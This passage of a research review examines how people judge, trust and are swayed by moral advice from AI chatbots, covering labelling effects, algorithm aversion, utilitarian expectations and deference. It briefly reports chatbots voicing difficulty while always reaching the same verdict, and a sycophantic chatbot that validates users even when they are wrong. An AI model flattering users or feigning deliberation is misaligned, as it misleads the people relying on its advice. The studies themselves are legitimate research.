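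The models report a struggle and then almost always favor the same values, which the researchers compare to crocodile tears. In the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?*, Kidd says that reporting difficulty will make a chatbot seem to take the dilemma seriously, much like a politician who pretends to agonize. This is plausible, but the experiment had no human raters, so it can't show that the report makes anyone trust the chatbot more. Also, the models reported difficulty because a questionnaire asked them to, and might not have mentioned it otherwise.

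These choices alone don't justify calling the models insincere. A judge can find a case very hard and still decide it the same way every time, and running one model 15 times is more like asking one person 15 times than asking 15 people. It would be odd to fault models both for changing their verdicts, as Cheung and colleagues do, and for keeping to them. The models also hedged more when both values were sacred, and their preferences in these tragic choices were weaker than the count of 52 suggests. On a scale where a lower number means a stronger preference for the first option, they averaged 2.65 for the tragic choices and 1.48 for the taboo choices.

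The order of the options may also have mattered. Worker safety was option 1, and even in the routine choices the models picked option 1 in 26 trials and option 2 in only three. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral answers. Repeating the Harvard test with the options reversed would show how much of the agreement is about safety rather than option order.

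### Clear and tactful writing as part of good advice

Some of what raters like about the prose makes the advice more useful, because advice has to help a particular person decide what to do. If an assistant told Ruth that her brother was a thief and she was his accomplice, she might stop reading before she reached the reasons, even if they were good. A clear, tactful reply with the same verdict would be better advice.

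Wording can also be part of the argument. When GPT-4 wrote that the robber had violated a right to safety, it named a principle that the student's passage only implied. Aharoni and colleagues accept that style and content may be hard to separate, since readers use word choice to work out what a writer means. They suggest that future studies might avoid the problem by using illustrations instead of text, though it would be hard to explain in a drawing why eating with one's fingers in a restaurant is not morally wrong.

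Still, both of Ruth's invented replies are clear and tactful, and they can't both be right about whether to report him. A fairer test of what raters notice would use strong and weak arguments for the same verdict, each written in both plain and polished prose. If polish led raters to score weak arguments above plainly written strong ones, high ratings would be a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning.

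## What changes when people know or believe that a machine wrote the verdict

Participants in blind comparisons don't know whether a person or a machine wrote each verdict. These comparisons may therefore overstate how credible an AI's verdict is to people who know that a machine wrote it, as ChatGPT users do.

Knowing or believing that a machine wrote a verdict may trigger algorithm aversion, the preference for human judgment. The term spread after 2015, when Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. On moral questions, many people object to the machine even before it has made a mistake.

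### Machines as moral decision-makers

The main evidence comes from *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018), a series of nine studies about driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes. In one, people rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for a human driver or an autonomous computer program to make life-and-death decisions on the road. The human driver averaged 4.33 and the program 2.80.

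People might have expected the program to decide badly, so other studies told them the outcome. In one story, a car has hit a child, who will probably be paralysed. An operation could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer system decides to operate. People rated the computer's role lower than the doctor's both when the operation succeeded (2.71 against 3.43) and, in a separate study, when the child died (1.91 against 2.81).

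Bigman and Gray attribute the gap in acceptability to people's belief that machines lack a full mind. In the version where Jason recovers, participants gave HealthComp 2.51 out of 5 for abilities such as planning and thinking, and only 1.26 for the capacity to feel pain, happiness or fear. Across the studies, these ratings statistically accounted for much of the gap. This evidence is correlational, and a more direct test gave the explanation little support. When HealthComp spoke in an expressive voice and described its own emotions, people credited it with more feeling but found its role no more acceptable.

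A better record helped more, but only when people compared HealthComp directly with Dr Jones. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of people chose HealthComp to decide, compared with 72% when HealthComp's rate was 95%. People who rated HealthComp alone found it no more acceptable at 95% than at 75%, even though they knew the average for doctors was 75%.

These findings concern machines that make the decision, whereas an AI assistant only gives advice. Bigman and Gray also asked 100 people to choose between HealthComp, Dr Jones, and Dr Jones with a recommendation from HealthComp. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose the doctor alone and 64 chose the doctor with the recommendation. They urge caution about this small study, but it suggests that much of the aversion is to machines making the final decision. Ruth still makes the final decision when she asks a chatbot about her brother. She also gets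 reasons, which HealthComp never gave, and can judge them for herself.

### Before and after reading the advice

In their second experiment, Meincke and colleagues randomly divided 642 people into three groups and showed each person five of the 20 letters to The Ethicist. One group read only the letters. The other two also read the replies by Appiah and GPT-4, which were correctly labeled for one group and unlabeled for the other.

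| What people read | What they chose | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only | The adviser they would prefer | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| Letter and labelled replies | The more useful reply | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Letter and unlabelled replies | The more useful reply | 46.3% | 53.7% |

The human's share was 19.4 percentage points lower among people who read labelled replies than among those who read only the letters. Removing the labels lowered it by another 6.9 points. Both differences were statistically significant.

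The two groups were asked different questions, which Meincke and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the 19.4-point drop, though their data can't show how much. People who saw only the letter were asked whether they would rather have advice from "a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT". People who saw the replies were asked which was more useful. Ruth might prefer to talk to a person, who could ask about her family and remember the answer, and still find ChatGPT's paragraph more useful. She could also imagine any human expert she liked when answering the first question, but for the second she would have to judge Appiah's actual reply.

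The replies themselves seem to have mattered. For four of the 20 letters, GPT-4's share was lower among people who had read its advice than among people who hadn't. One was about moving unattended gear on a beach, and another was about paying to enter a Confederate historical site. The wording changed in the same way for every letter, so it can't easily explain the opposite result for these four. Meincke and colleagues noticed afterwards that the four letters were less emotional than the rest, and that Appiah had said clearly what to do while GPT-4 had been more abstract.

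The 6.9 points are easier to interpret because only the labels differed between the two groups, so knowing the source moved about seven choices in every hundred from GPT-4 to Appiah. Some algorithm aversion remained after people read the advice, but it was much weaker than you would expect from the 72.6%, and people who knew the source split almost evenly.

The 72.6% figure may matter more outside the laboratory, because someone who would rather ask a person may never read the AI's reply.

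### Guessing who the author was

Text often reaches readers without a label, for example when a friend forwards advice or a stranger replies on a forum. Readers may then guess who wrote it. Garcia and colleagues studied these guesses using answers that 30 people and two GPT-3.5-generation models, davinci-002 and davinci-003, gave to 60 scenarios. Some scenarios had no moral content, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were moral dilemmas, including "personal" ones in which the reader would have to harm someone directly.

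In the main comparison, 153 raters judged about 45 answers each. They knew the set mixed human and AI answers, and they earned a small bonus each time they correctly guessed which kind they were reading. They also said whether they agreed with each decision and with the reasons for it. Another 77 people later rated a disguised version of the AI answers.

Raters guessed correctly 64% of the time when the AI answers came from davinci-002 and 71% when they came from davinci-003, the newer model. One giveaway was that the models often repeated the question's wording. If the question was whether an action was appropriate, the answer would begin by stating that it was or was not appropriate.

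In the blind comparisons, raters agreed more with the AI's answers than with people's in the personal dilemmas. But when Garcia and colleagues sorted the same ratings by who the raters *thought* had written each answer, raters agreed less with the answers they attributed to AI, in all three types of scenario. They seemed to like the AI's moral reasoning as long as they thought a person had written it.

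However, neither model's raters clearly showed both the preference for AI answers and the penalty for suspected AI authorship. In personal dilemmas, the preference was clear for davinci-003 (d = 0.67) but not statistically significant for davinci-002 (d = 0.31). The penalty was large for davinci-002 (d = 0.84) and close to zero for davinci-003 (d = 0.11). The models' verdicts also differed. Davinci-003's were less favorable than people's to harming one person to save several, and raters may have preferred them simply because they agreed.

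Garcia and colleagues also recorded raters' beliefs about the source rather than assigning them, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. A rater may agree less because she thinks a machine wrote the answer, or she may find the answer repellent and conclude that only a machine could have written it. Words such as "save" and "sacrificing" tended to go with both disagreement and the suspicion that an AI wrote the answer, perhaps because people expect machines to treat lives as quantities to be weighed. Meincke and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the labels themselves. Their result shows that knowledge of the source can lower an AI's standing, but the gap in Garcia and colleagues' data shouldn't be read as the size of that effect.

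#### Typos, length and the word "I"

Raters were more likely to think a person had written an answer if it was short, contained typos or used the first person. These were sensible clues, since the models wrote longer answers, rarely made mistakes and used "I" less often.

However, none of the three features was consistently linked to agreement. Garcia and colleagues infer that such features affect agreement only through beliefs about the author. A typo makes the answer seem human, and people are readier to agree with a human. Their data support the first step well, but if the second effect were strong, answers with typos should have received somewhat more agreement overall, and they didn't. Typos may also make a writer look careless, which would cancel the benefit. Or people may guess that a human wrote an answer because they agree with it.

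For the disguised version, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite davinci-002's answers in under 120 characters, with simpler words and an occasional spelling mistake. GPT-3.5 made so many mistakes that the researchers had to correct about a fifth of them. In the personal dilemmas, raters' accuracy at guessing whether a human or an AI wrote an answer fell below 60% but stayed above chance. Raters still treated typos as a sign of a human author, even though the AI answers now contained just as many. They also still agreed less with answers they attributed to AI (d = 0.40 in the personal dilemmas).

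These models are several generations old, and Garcia and colleagues say the detection rates and the size of both effects need retesting on newer ones. They expect the penalty for suspected AI authorship to last longest, because they think it comes from people favouring their own group and not from anything in the text.

### Dislike of AI or favour towards humans

When people rate a reply labelled as human higher than one labelled as AI, the AI label may have lowered one rating or the human label may have raised the other. To tell these apart, researchers need ratings of the same texts without labels.

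Meincke and colleagues collected such ratings on a seven-point scale. Their estimates imply that GPT-4 averaged 5.05 without labels and 4.90 with them, while Appiah averaged 4.94 without labels and 5.18 with them. Labelling therefore lowered GPT-4's average by about 0.15 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and raised Appiah's by about 0.24. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the labels changed ratings more because people favoured the human than because they disliked the machine.

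*Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023) compared texts by ten professional writers from a large consulting firm with texts by ChatGPT running GPT-4. The texts were advertisements for products such as an air fryer and campaign messages on subjects such as recycling and racism. Readers rated a text more highly if they knew that a professional had written it, but knowing that ChatGPT had written it made no difference. Even when readers knew who had written each text, they rated ChatGPT's at least as highly as the professionals'.

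Zhang and Gosline also tested whether the human label affected ratings only because it led readers to expect professional work. They told another group that the texts came from industry professionals and a state-of-the-art AI, without saying who had written which. Ratings did not rise, so a general promise of quality wasn't enough to raise them. Advertisements are very different from moral verdicts, though, and Bigman and Gray's results suggest that people may object more to machines making moral judgments.

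Other experiments show that labels have a strong effect, but not which label causes it. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues used rephrased texts, news summaries and persuasive writing. Raters couldn't tell human from AI texts when neither was labelled, yet they favoured texts marked "Human Generated" over those marked "AI Generated" by a preference score of more than 30%.

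Who the human is also matters. In the donation experiment, Maier and colleagues told people truthfully whether they were chatting with an AI or a person, and people still found the AI more trustworthy. But the person was another paid participant, not a professor of philosophy. Only 64% of those advised by a human believed they were talking to one, though trust in the AI was still higher when the researchers included only that 64% of the human-advised group.

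If labeling who wrote a verdict mainly makes human verdicts more credible, the label hurts an AI most when its verdict appears beside a human's. It should do less harm when someone consults a chatbot alone and has no human answer to compare.

### Whether labels reduce influence

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the research, describes one experiment in which people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its author was less competent. Their opinion of the advice and their intention to use or share it didn't change.

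The most direct test is *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. According to the 2025 preprint, GPT-4o wrote the messages and people read them in July 2024. The researchers told some people that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

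Support rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, with a margin of error from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. The increase differed by only 0.1 points between the AI label and no label, even though 95% of people who saw the AI label believed that an AI had written the message, compared with 31% of those who saw no label.

Some people may have reacted more strongly to the label. Among those who believed it, the AI's disadvantage against the human expert was 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance. Older people shifted their views about three points less for the AI than for the human.

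Gallegos and colleagues chose little-discussed policies because people are easier to persuade when they have no firm opinion. Ruth already has a view about loyalty to her brother, and she might use a label as an excuse to dismiss advice she dislikes. The label in the experiment was also flattering, since it described the AI as an expert trained in US policy. A plain "written by AI" label might have made the messages less persuasive.

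Other research is mixed. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, reports that an "AI-written" label made corrections of false health claims less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this. It also describes an experiment with 554 people in which talking to an AI weakened belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more if people thought they were talking to a human. Yet Gallegos and colleagues cite a similar experiment in which the label made no significant difference. A meta-analysis of 121 experiments, summarized in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, found that AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, but AI had less effect on what people intended to do.

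Labels have a larger effect on images than on written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels reduced belief in an AI-generated image's implied claim by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations. This is probably because a photograph counts as evidence only if a camera took it, so the label removes the reason to believe the claim. Learning who wrote an argument for reporting benefit fraud, however, doesn't change how good the argument is.

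People who open a chatbot already know what it is, so they may learn nothing from a reminder. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that took their side. A banner identifying the chatbot as AI, not human, had no detectable effect on trust, on how right people felt or on their willingness to repair the relationship. In a related experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2026), knowing that a reply came from an AI did not protect people from its influence, according to The Decoder.

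Ibrahim and colleagues also tested a more specific banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". It reduced moral trust (d = −0.18), performance trust (d = −0.11) and willingness to return (d = −0.15). People who saw it felt about as sure that they were right as people who saw no banner. A small benefit is still possible, because the margin of error on this result reaches 0.19 and the researchers had planned to treat only effects below 0.15 as negligible.

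## Which kinds of moral reasoning people trust from a machine

People's trust in a moral verdict depends on the verdict itself, the reasoning behind it, and who gave it. Psychologists usually study this with sacrificial dilemmas, in which somebody can save several people by harming one. In a well-known example, a man called David is hiding from enemy soldiers with his baby and five other people. The baby starts to cry, and the soldiers will find and kill the other five unless David smothers the baby.

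Utilitarianism is the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare, counting everyone equally. A utilitarian would tell David to smother the baby, because one death is better than five. Rule-based reasoning, which philosophers call deontological, starts from duties and rights that hold even when breaking them would do more good. On this view, David must not smother the baby, because killing an innocent child is wrong.

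The same contrast can arise in the ordinary advice people seek from AI assistants, which rarely concerns killing. A utilitarian reply to Ruth would weigh the harm from her brother's fraud against the harm that reporting him would do to his family. A rule-based reply might start from a duty to be honest or from the loyalty she owes him.

### Verdicts as evidence of character

People treat a moral verdict as evidence about the person who gives it. If a friend told you that he would smother a baby to save several other people, you might accept his arithmetic and still feel less safe around him. In 2016, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett reported that participants rated people who refused to push a man off a footbridge to save five others as more trustworthy than people who would push him. Participants also trusted the refusers more in an economic game.

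*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) discusses two explanations for why people distrust utilitarians. Someone who won't sacrifice others may be a safer friend or partner, and someone who follows simple rules may be easier to predict. There is some evidence for both. Participants distrusted a utilitarian less if he said the decision had been very difficult. In another study, the distrust disappeared when researchers made the utilitarians seem more predictable.

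The finding about difficulty is relevant to Hubbard and colleagues' "crocodile tears". If people react to chatbots as they do to each other, a chatbot that calls a choice hard may gain some trust, even if it makes the same choice every time.

Trust also depends on the adviser's role. People who put the general good ahead of their own friends and family seem like worse friends but better political leaders. It isn't obvious whether an AI adviser is more like a friend or a political leader.

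### Artificial moral advisers

Myers and Everett ran four preregistered studies with 2,604 people in the UK on how people judge "artificial moral advisors" (AI systems designed to help with ethical decisions). In the first, 1,008 people read about either two human experts or two AI advisers. For each dilemma, they said what they thought should be done, read an adviser's recommendation and rated the adviser's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. One adviser recommended a sacrifice for the greater good, and the other, in a different dilemma, rejected one because killing people "is just wrong". The human and AI advisers gave the same justifications.

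People trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones, though they still tended to rate the AI advisers above the midpoint of the scale. They were also less willing to trust the AI advisers on other issues, and said they would blame someone more for following an AI's advice than a human's. The human advisers were experts with extensive training, which may explain part of the gap.

The effect of the advice depended on the dilemma. In some dilemmas, one person's death was a side effect of saving the others, as when someone could divert poisonous gas from a room with six hospital patients into a room with one soldier. In others, such as the crying baby dilemma, killing one person was the means of saving the rest.

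The second study, with 1,030 people, kept the dilemmas about killing as a means and added choices between helping strangers and helping someone closer. In one, Simon has saved money to give away. He can give it to a malaria charity that would save many children's lives, or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school.

| Dilemma | Favoured the utilitarian option | Opposed it | Adviser trusted more | After allowing for agreement |
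|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing as a side effect (study 1) | 70% | 18% | Utilitarian | Rule-based |
| Killing as a means (study 1) | 42% | 46% | Rule-based | Rule-based |
| Killing as a means (study 2) | 45% | 47% | Rule-based | Rule-based |
| Helping strangers over someone closer (study 2) | 22% | 67% | Rule-based | No clear difference |

The last column shows what remained after Myers and Everett statistically adjusted for how far each person agreed with the advice. In choices like Simon's, the distrust of utilitarian advisers disappeared, so people had apparently distrusted these advisers because they disagreed with the advice. Disagreement is a weaker explanation in dilemmas where killing is the means, because people split almost evenly on those and still trusted the utilitarian advisers less.

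In the second study, this remaining distrust was stronger toward human advisers than toward AI advisers. Myers and Everett suggest that AI advisers could therefore be useful for raising options that a person would avoid mentioning for fear of the social consequences.

### Agreement with the verdict

Even where the type of advice mattered, agreement mattered much more. For killing as a means in the first study, the coefficient for agreement was 0.58, compared with 0.09 for the type of advice. The coefficients aren't strictly comparable, because agreement varied along a scale and there were only two types of advice, but the difference is large.

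Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, go further and question whether people prefer rule-followers at all. In their trust games, a player receives ten credits and decides how many to give to a partner. Those credits are tripled, and the partner decides how many to return, so giving a lot is profitable only if the partner is trustworthy. The 930 North American participants first played with a partner they knew nothing about. In each of the next eight games, they learned how their partner had answered a version of the poisonous gas dilemma and also answered it themselves.

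People who would divert the gas gave about 2.7 credits more to partners who agreed with them than to partners who refused. People who wouldn't divert it gave about 1.5 credits more to partners who also refused. Utilitarian partners received more credits overall only because most participants favoured diverting the gas.

Bostyn and colleagues also varied five features of the dilemma, such as whether the gas was lethal and whether the decision-maker had caused the leak. The number of people saved had the biggest effect, but it was small. Among people who would divert the gas, the advantage of a like-minded partner was 2.9 credits when the larger group was at risk and 2.4 when the smaller group was.

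Earlier studies may have found a general preference for rule-followers because they mostly used dilemmas in which most people reject the sacrifice. One of Everett, Pizarro and Crockett's own dilemmas fits this explanation. In it, a wounded soldier who is about to be captured asks a comrade to kill him to spare him torture. Most people approve of the killing, and participants trusted those who supported it more than those who would leave him behind.

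The partners in the trust games were human, and the main experiment used only one basic dilemma. But Bostyn and colleagues found the same pattern in a pilot study of 272 people that included the footbridge dilemma, where most people side with the rule. They also excluded a third of their original sample, mainly because of a comprehension question that may have been confusing, but including those people didn't change the conclusions.

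Everett says in the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* that trust in AI depends partly on whether people are comfortable with the kind of moral reasoning it uses. Bostyn and colleagues' results suggest that many people are comfortable with whichever kind supports their own verdict. Both views can be right if agreement with a person's verdict has a large effect on trust and a willingness to kill has a small, separate effect.

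Myers and Everett defend their focus on overall trust partly by arguing that a widely available adviser is unlikely to know a user's view in advance. But users often reveal their view, as Ruth did when she said she was inclined to keep quiet.

### Expecting a utilitarian machine

In the second study, Myers and Everett also asked people how surprising the advice was. People expected more utilitarian advice from AI and more rule-based advice from humans. They tended to trust advisers less when the advice surprised them, which may be why an AI that recommended killing lost less trust than a human who did.

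The last two studies left out the labels and asked people to guess which advisers were machines. In the larger one, 377 people read about James, whose workplace contains a bomb. The bomber will cancel the explosion if James kills one colleague at random, which would save the other five. One variation replaced James with Julie, which shouldn't affect the verdict. Another put about 1,000 other people in the building, which arguably should. Four advisers answered all three versions:

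- One always recommended killing.
- One never did.
- One recommended it only to save the 1,000.
- One recommended it only when the decision was Julie's.

After rating the advisers, participants learned that at least one was an AI. Their most common guess for the AI was the adviser who always recommended killing (48.5% of choices), and their most common guess for the human was the one who never did (38.2%). Random guessing would have given each adviser 25%. In the smaller study, 189 people judged three advisers, none of whom always recommended killing. They thought the adviser whose advice changed for an irrelevant reason was the most likely to be an AI.

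In both of Myers and Everett's studies, people put most trust in the adviser who never recommended killing and least in the one who changed their advice for an irrelevant reason. Myers and Everett had predicted that people would most trust the adviser who changed only for a good reason. They conclude that people value consistency. But in the larger study, trust in the adviser who always recommended killing did not differ significantly from trust in the one who changed their advice to save 1,000 people, so consistency alone doesn't seem to increase trust much. Chatbots can be as erratic as the least trusted adviser, but unlike these participants, their users rarely see several answers side by side.

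Current chatbots may also be less utilitarian than people expect. Most of the models Cheung and colleagues tested leaned towards doing nothing, which is the rule-based choice in a typical sacrificial dilemma. The expectation that AI is utilitarian could still affect how people read an answer. It fits Garcia and colleagues' finding that people were more likely to disagree with answers containing words such as "save" and "sacrificing", and more likely to suspect that an AI wrote them.

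In their first two studies, Myers and Everett asked participants to imagine taking a different moral problem to the same adviser. The more people had agreed with a human adviser, the more they expected to agree again, but the more they had agreed with an AI adviser, the less they expected to. The researchers take this to mean that people see good advice from an AI as more likely to be a fluke. The difference was small in both studies, and participants had seen only one piece of advice from each adviser, far less than someone who has used the same assistant for a year.

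### Tone and stakes

Myers and Everett's advisers gave brief written recommendations, but people normally talk to a chatbot and notice its manner. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Not warm or cold, but appropriate*, studied how a chatbot's manner and its moral reasoning work together. The 447 participants, mostly young and well-educated city dwellers in China, first chatted with an AI about stress for around six minutes, according to Dolan's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (2026). The chatbot was warm and used emojis with some participants, and was formal, logical and efficient with others.

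Participants then read a dilemma that involved either a risk of death or only non-lethal harm. The chatbot gave a scripted answer that either accepted harm to one person for the greater good or refused to cause harm. Participants rated the chatbot's trustworthiness, its moral agency (whether it could make deliberate choices and be accountable for them) and its capacity for moral emotions such as concern.

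A chatbot's style alone made little difference to perceptions of its moral agency or emotion. People tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy and more capable of moral emotion when the stakes were low, but they attributed more agency and emotion to the formal one when lives were at risk, especially if it gave utilitarian advice. Zhang and Zhao conclude that the fit between style, advice and stakes matters more than warmth or competence alone.

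That conclusion is plausible, since emojis would be jarring in a discussion of who should die. But three factors with two versions each make eight combinations, with about 56 people in each, which is few for detecting how all three factors interact. The right tone is also hard to predict. Ruth's question is serious, but nobody will die, and the experiment doesn't show where her case falls between the two kinds of dilemma.

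Participants also attributed slightly more moral emotion to the chatbot when it accepted the sacrifice than when it refused. Zhang suggests they may have seen concern for saving as many lives as possible rather than cold calculation. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Myers and Everett's finding that British participants distrusted advisers who recommended killing as a means, because a person can think an adviser cares and still not trust its judgment. The two experiments also used different dilemmas and types of interaction, so they don't show that Chinese and British people disagree about utilitarian machines.

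### Whether people see a mind behind the verdict

A verdict can reveal an AI's character only if the AI has one, and people don't think AI has much of a mind. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 AI systems and other entities. They placed AI's capacity to plan and act between that of inanimate objects and ants. They rated ChatGPT as no more capable of feeling pleasure and pain than a rock.

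People still vary in how much agency they see in a chatbot. In Liew and colleagues' survey, those who thought chatbots more capable of acting independently and intentionally also thought them better at telling right from wrong. Seeing a chatbot as humanlike or lively was linked to seeing it as moral only through perceived agency. Seeing it as likeable or intelligent was also linked to seeing it as moral, but not through perceived agency. Someone can apparently think that a chatbot understands right and wrong without thinking that it acts independently and intentionally.

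Each of these links was small, and together the four attributes and perceived agency explained about 31% of the variation in perceived morality. Most respondents were students aged 18 to 23, and the survey didn't compare utilitarian with rule-based advice. But experimental evidence supports the link with intelligence. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, people expected an AI to be more moral if the researchers had presented it as more intelligent.

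If people see fewer motives behind a machine's verdict, they might accept from it a judgment that would seem spiteful from a person. Springer Nature Communities' *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* describes two experiments that offer limited evidence of this. The experiments concern refusing to help someone who has a reputation for not helping others, which researchers call justified defection. The researchers chose this behaviour because people are reluctant to call it good or bad, so reactions to an AI's judgment should depend less on whether it matches a view they already hold.

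In the first experiment, participants read about an employee who refused to help a selfish colleague, and most rated the refusal close to neutral. They then saw a human or AI manager judge the refusal as good or bad. Participants were somewhat less accepting of negative judgments, but whether the manager was a human or an AI made no significant difference.

In the second experiment, people saw two opposing judgments side by side, made by a human and an AI, two humans or two AIs. They favoured the AI's judgment when the AI approved of the refusal and the human condemned it, but had no clear preference in any other case, including when the human approved and the AI condemned it.

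The study's tentative explanation is that a human who approves may seem to endorse retaliation, while an AI seems to apply a rule. The study did not measure what motives people inferred, and the comparison between two AIs doesn't fit the explanation well. If an AI's approval seems free of spite, people should have preferred the approving AI to the condemning one, but they showed no clear preference. The finding was the only clear result among several comparisons and could be due to chance, so it needs repeating before anyone concludes that people would rather leave awkward judgments to a machine.

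## Whether credible advice changes judgments and actions

In experiments, people's ratings of an adviser or its advice are a poor guide to how much the advice influences them. People change their moral judgments after reading advice from a chatbot that they rate below a human expert. They also praise a chatbot's advice but then, on average, act much as they would have without it.

### Contradictory advice about the trolley problem

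Much of the research on influence builds on a short experiment in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023). Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, the researchers asked it several times, in slightly different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Sometimes it argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They kept three answers of each kind and showed each participant one, along with a version of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger into its path. The researchers told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser.

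In both versions, people were more likely to approve of the sacrifice if the advice favoured it. In the bridge version, the advice reversed the majority's view. The advice had almost as much effect when people knew it came from a chatbot.

When the researchers asked people whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, 80% said yes. Some of them were surely right, since many would have agreed with the advice anyway. But the judgments people said they would have made alone still leaned clearly towards the advice they had read, which shouldn't have happened if they could tell how much it had affected them. Only 67% thought that the other participants would have made the same judgments without advice.

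The experiment may overstate the effect. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 Americans but analysed only the 767 who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. They had preregistered this rule, and it makes sense to study people who took the advice in. But participants who had forgotten the advice might assume it matched their own answer, and would then pass the check only if it did. The sample would then include too many people who seemed to have followed the advice.

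The experiment also had no group without advice. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, included one in a study in Japan. Without advice, 50.5% of 111 people approved of diverting the trolley (the switch problem) and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger (the bridge problem). Ikeda then gave new participants advice from GPT-4, which they believed came from either ChatGPT or an expert in morality. The advice shifted judgments in its direction on the switch problem, regardless of the believed source, but made no detectable difference on the bridge problem. Ikeda suggests that logical advice may have little effect on a judgment driven by strong negative emotion, and that Japanese participants may have been especially hard to persuade in this case. Ikeda also analysed all participants, whereas Krügel and colleagues used a check that removed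 most of their sample.

In Ikeda's experiment, trust in AI did not predict who changed their answer. People who said they found decisions difficult and tended to reconsider them were more likely to change. However, Ikeda measured change by comparing people's answers with the answers they said they would have given without advice, and Krügel and colleagues' results suggest that people are bad at judging how they would have answered without it.

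### Advice without reasons

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested whether people accept a chatbot's moral advice because the advice comes with an argument. The 1,269 participants considered another sacrificial dilemma, and some read a bare recommendation while others read one with a short argument. The argument did not make people more likely to accept the advice, whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or from a moral adviser.

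The researchers suggest that people in a dilemma want relief from it, and that advice offers an easy way out. Ruth, for example, might welcome an assistant's instruction to report her brother mainly because she could then stop thinking about the dilemma. On this view, other advisers pose the same danger, but chatbots make advice available at any hour on almost any subject. Ikeda's finding about people who struggle with decisions fits this explanation, since they should want relief the most. But people may instead have assumed that the adviser knew better, or taken the recommendation as a hint about the expected answer. *Justification optional* (2026), the published version, says more cautiously that advice "might" offer an easy escape.

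*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used ordinary moral problems because people seldom have to decide whether to kill a stranger. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it could sell for $300 online.

In the first experiment, 189 people in the UK read GPT-4o's arguments for either the selfish or the altruistic option in six dilemmas. Selfish advice made their answers roughly 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale than altruistic advice did. The advice was about equally persuasive whether people thought it came from ChatGPT or from a man with a PhD in philosophy, although they rated the philosopher more reliable.

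The second experiment, with 490 people, tested much stronger grounds for distrust. Participants first asked their own questions of an assistant called AdviceAI, which the researchers had set up to give either useful or useless advice. When one participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the useful version's advice at 38 and the useless version's at −33. Both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice about a moral dilemma. The researchers' estimates imply that selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option in both groups, so the earlier useless advice does not seem to have reduced the assistant's influence.

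In the third experiment, with 663 people, AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option and gave sensible reasons, absurd reasons or none. One absurd reason was that a laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated if it sold for only $200. The recommendation without reasons moved people about seven points towards the selfish option, and adding sensible reasons did not move them significantly further. Absurd reasons moved them about seven points the other way, which the researchers had not predicted.

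Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to moral advice as long as it seems good enough, and check it only for obvious faults. This worries them because people who adopt a moral view on someone else's word may not understand why it is right. If Ruth reported her brother only because an assistant told her to, she would struggle to explain her decision to him, or to decide what to do about a friend who had done something similar.

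A less worrying interpretation is that people may have supplied the argument themselves once the recommendation drew their attention to one side. The version without reasons still described the problem, including the extra $100, which is the main reason to sell the laptop online. People can see without help that $300 is more than $200, or that five lives are more than one. To separate deference from reasoning, researchers would need dilemmas in which the best argument is one that most people haven't thought of.

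### High ratings with no detectable effect on donations

Maier and colleagues found the reverse pattern in an experiment on charitable giving. People trusted the AI adviser more than the human ones, but the donations of those it advised did not differ significantly from those of people advised by a human or by nobody. Participants also rated the AI as more rational than the human advisers (d = 0.98) and its advice as more convincing (d = 0.91). The final sample of 572 people included the human advisers and 423 people who decided how to divide the prize. The AI adviser was ChatGPT-5.5, several generations newer than the chatbot in the trolley experiment.

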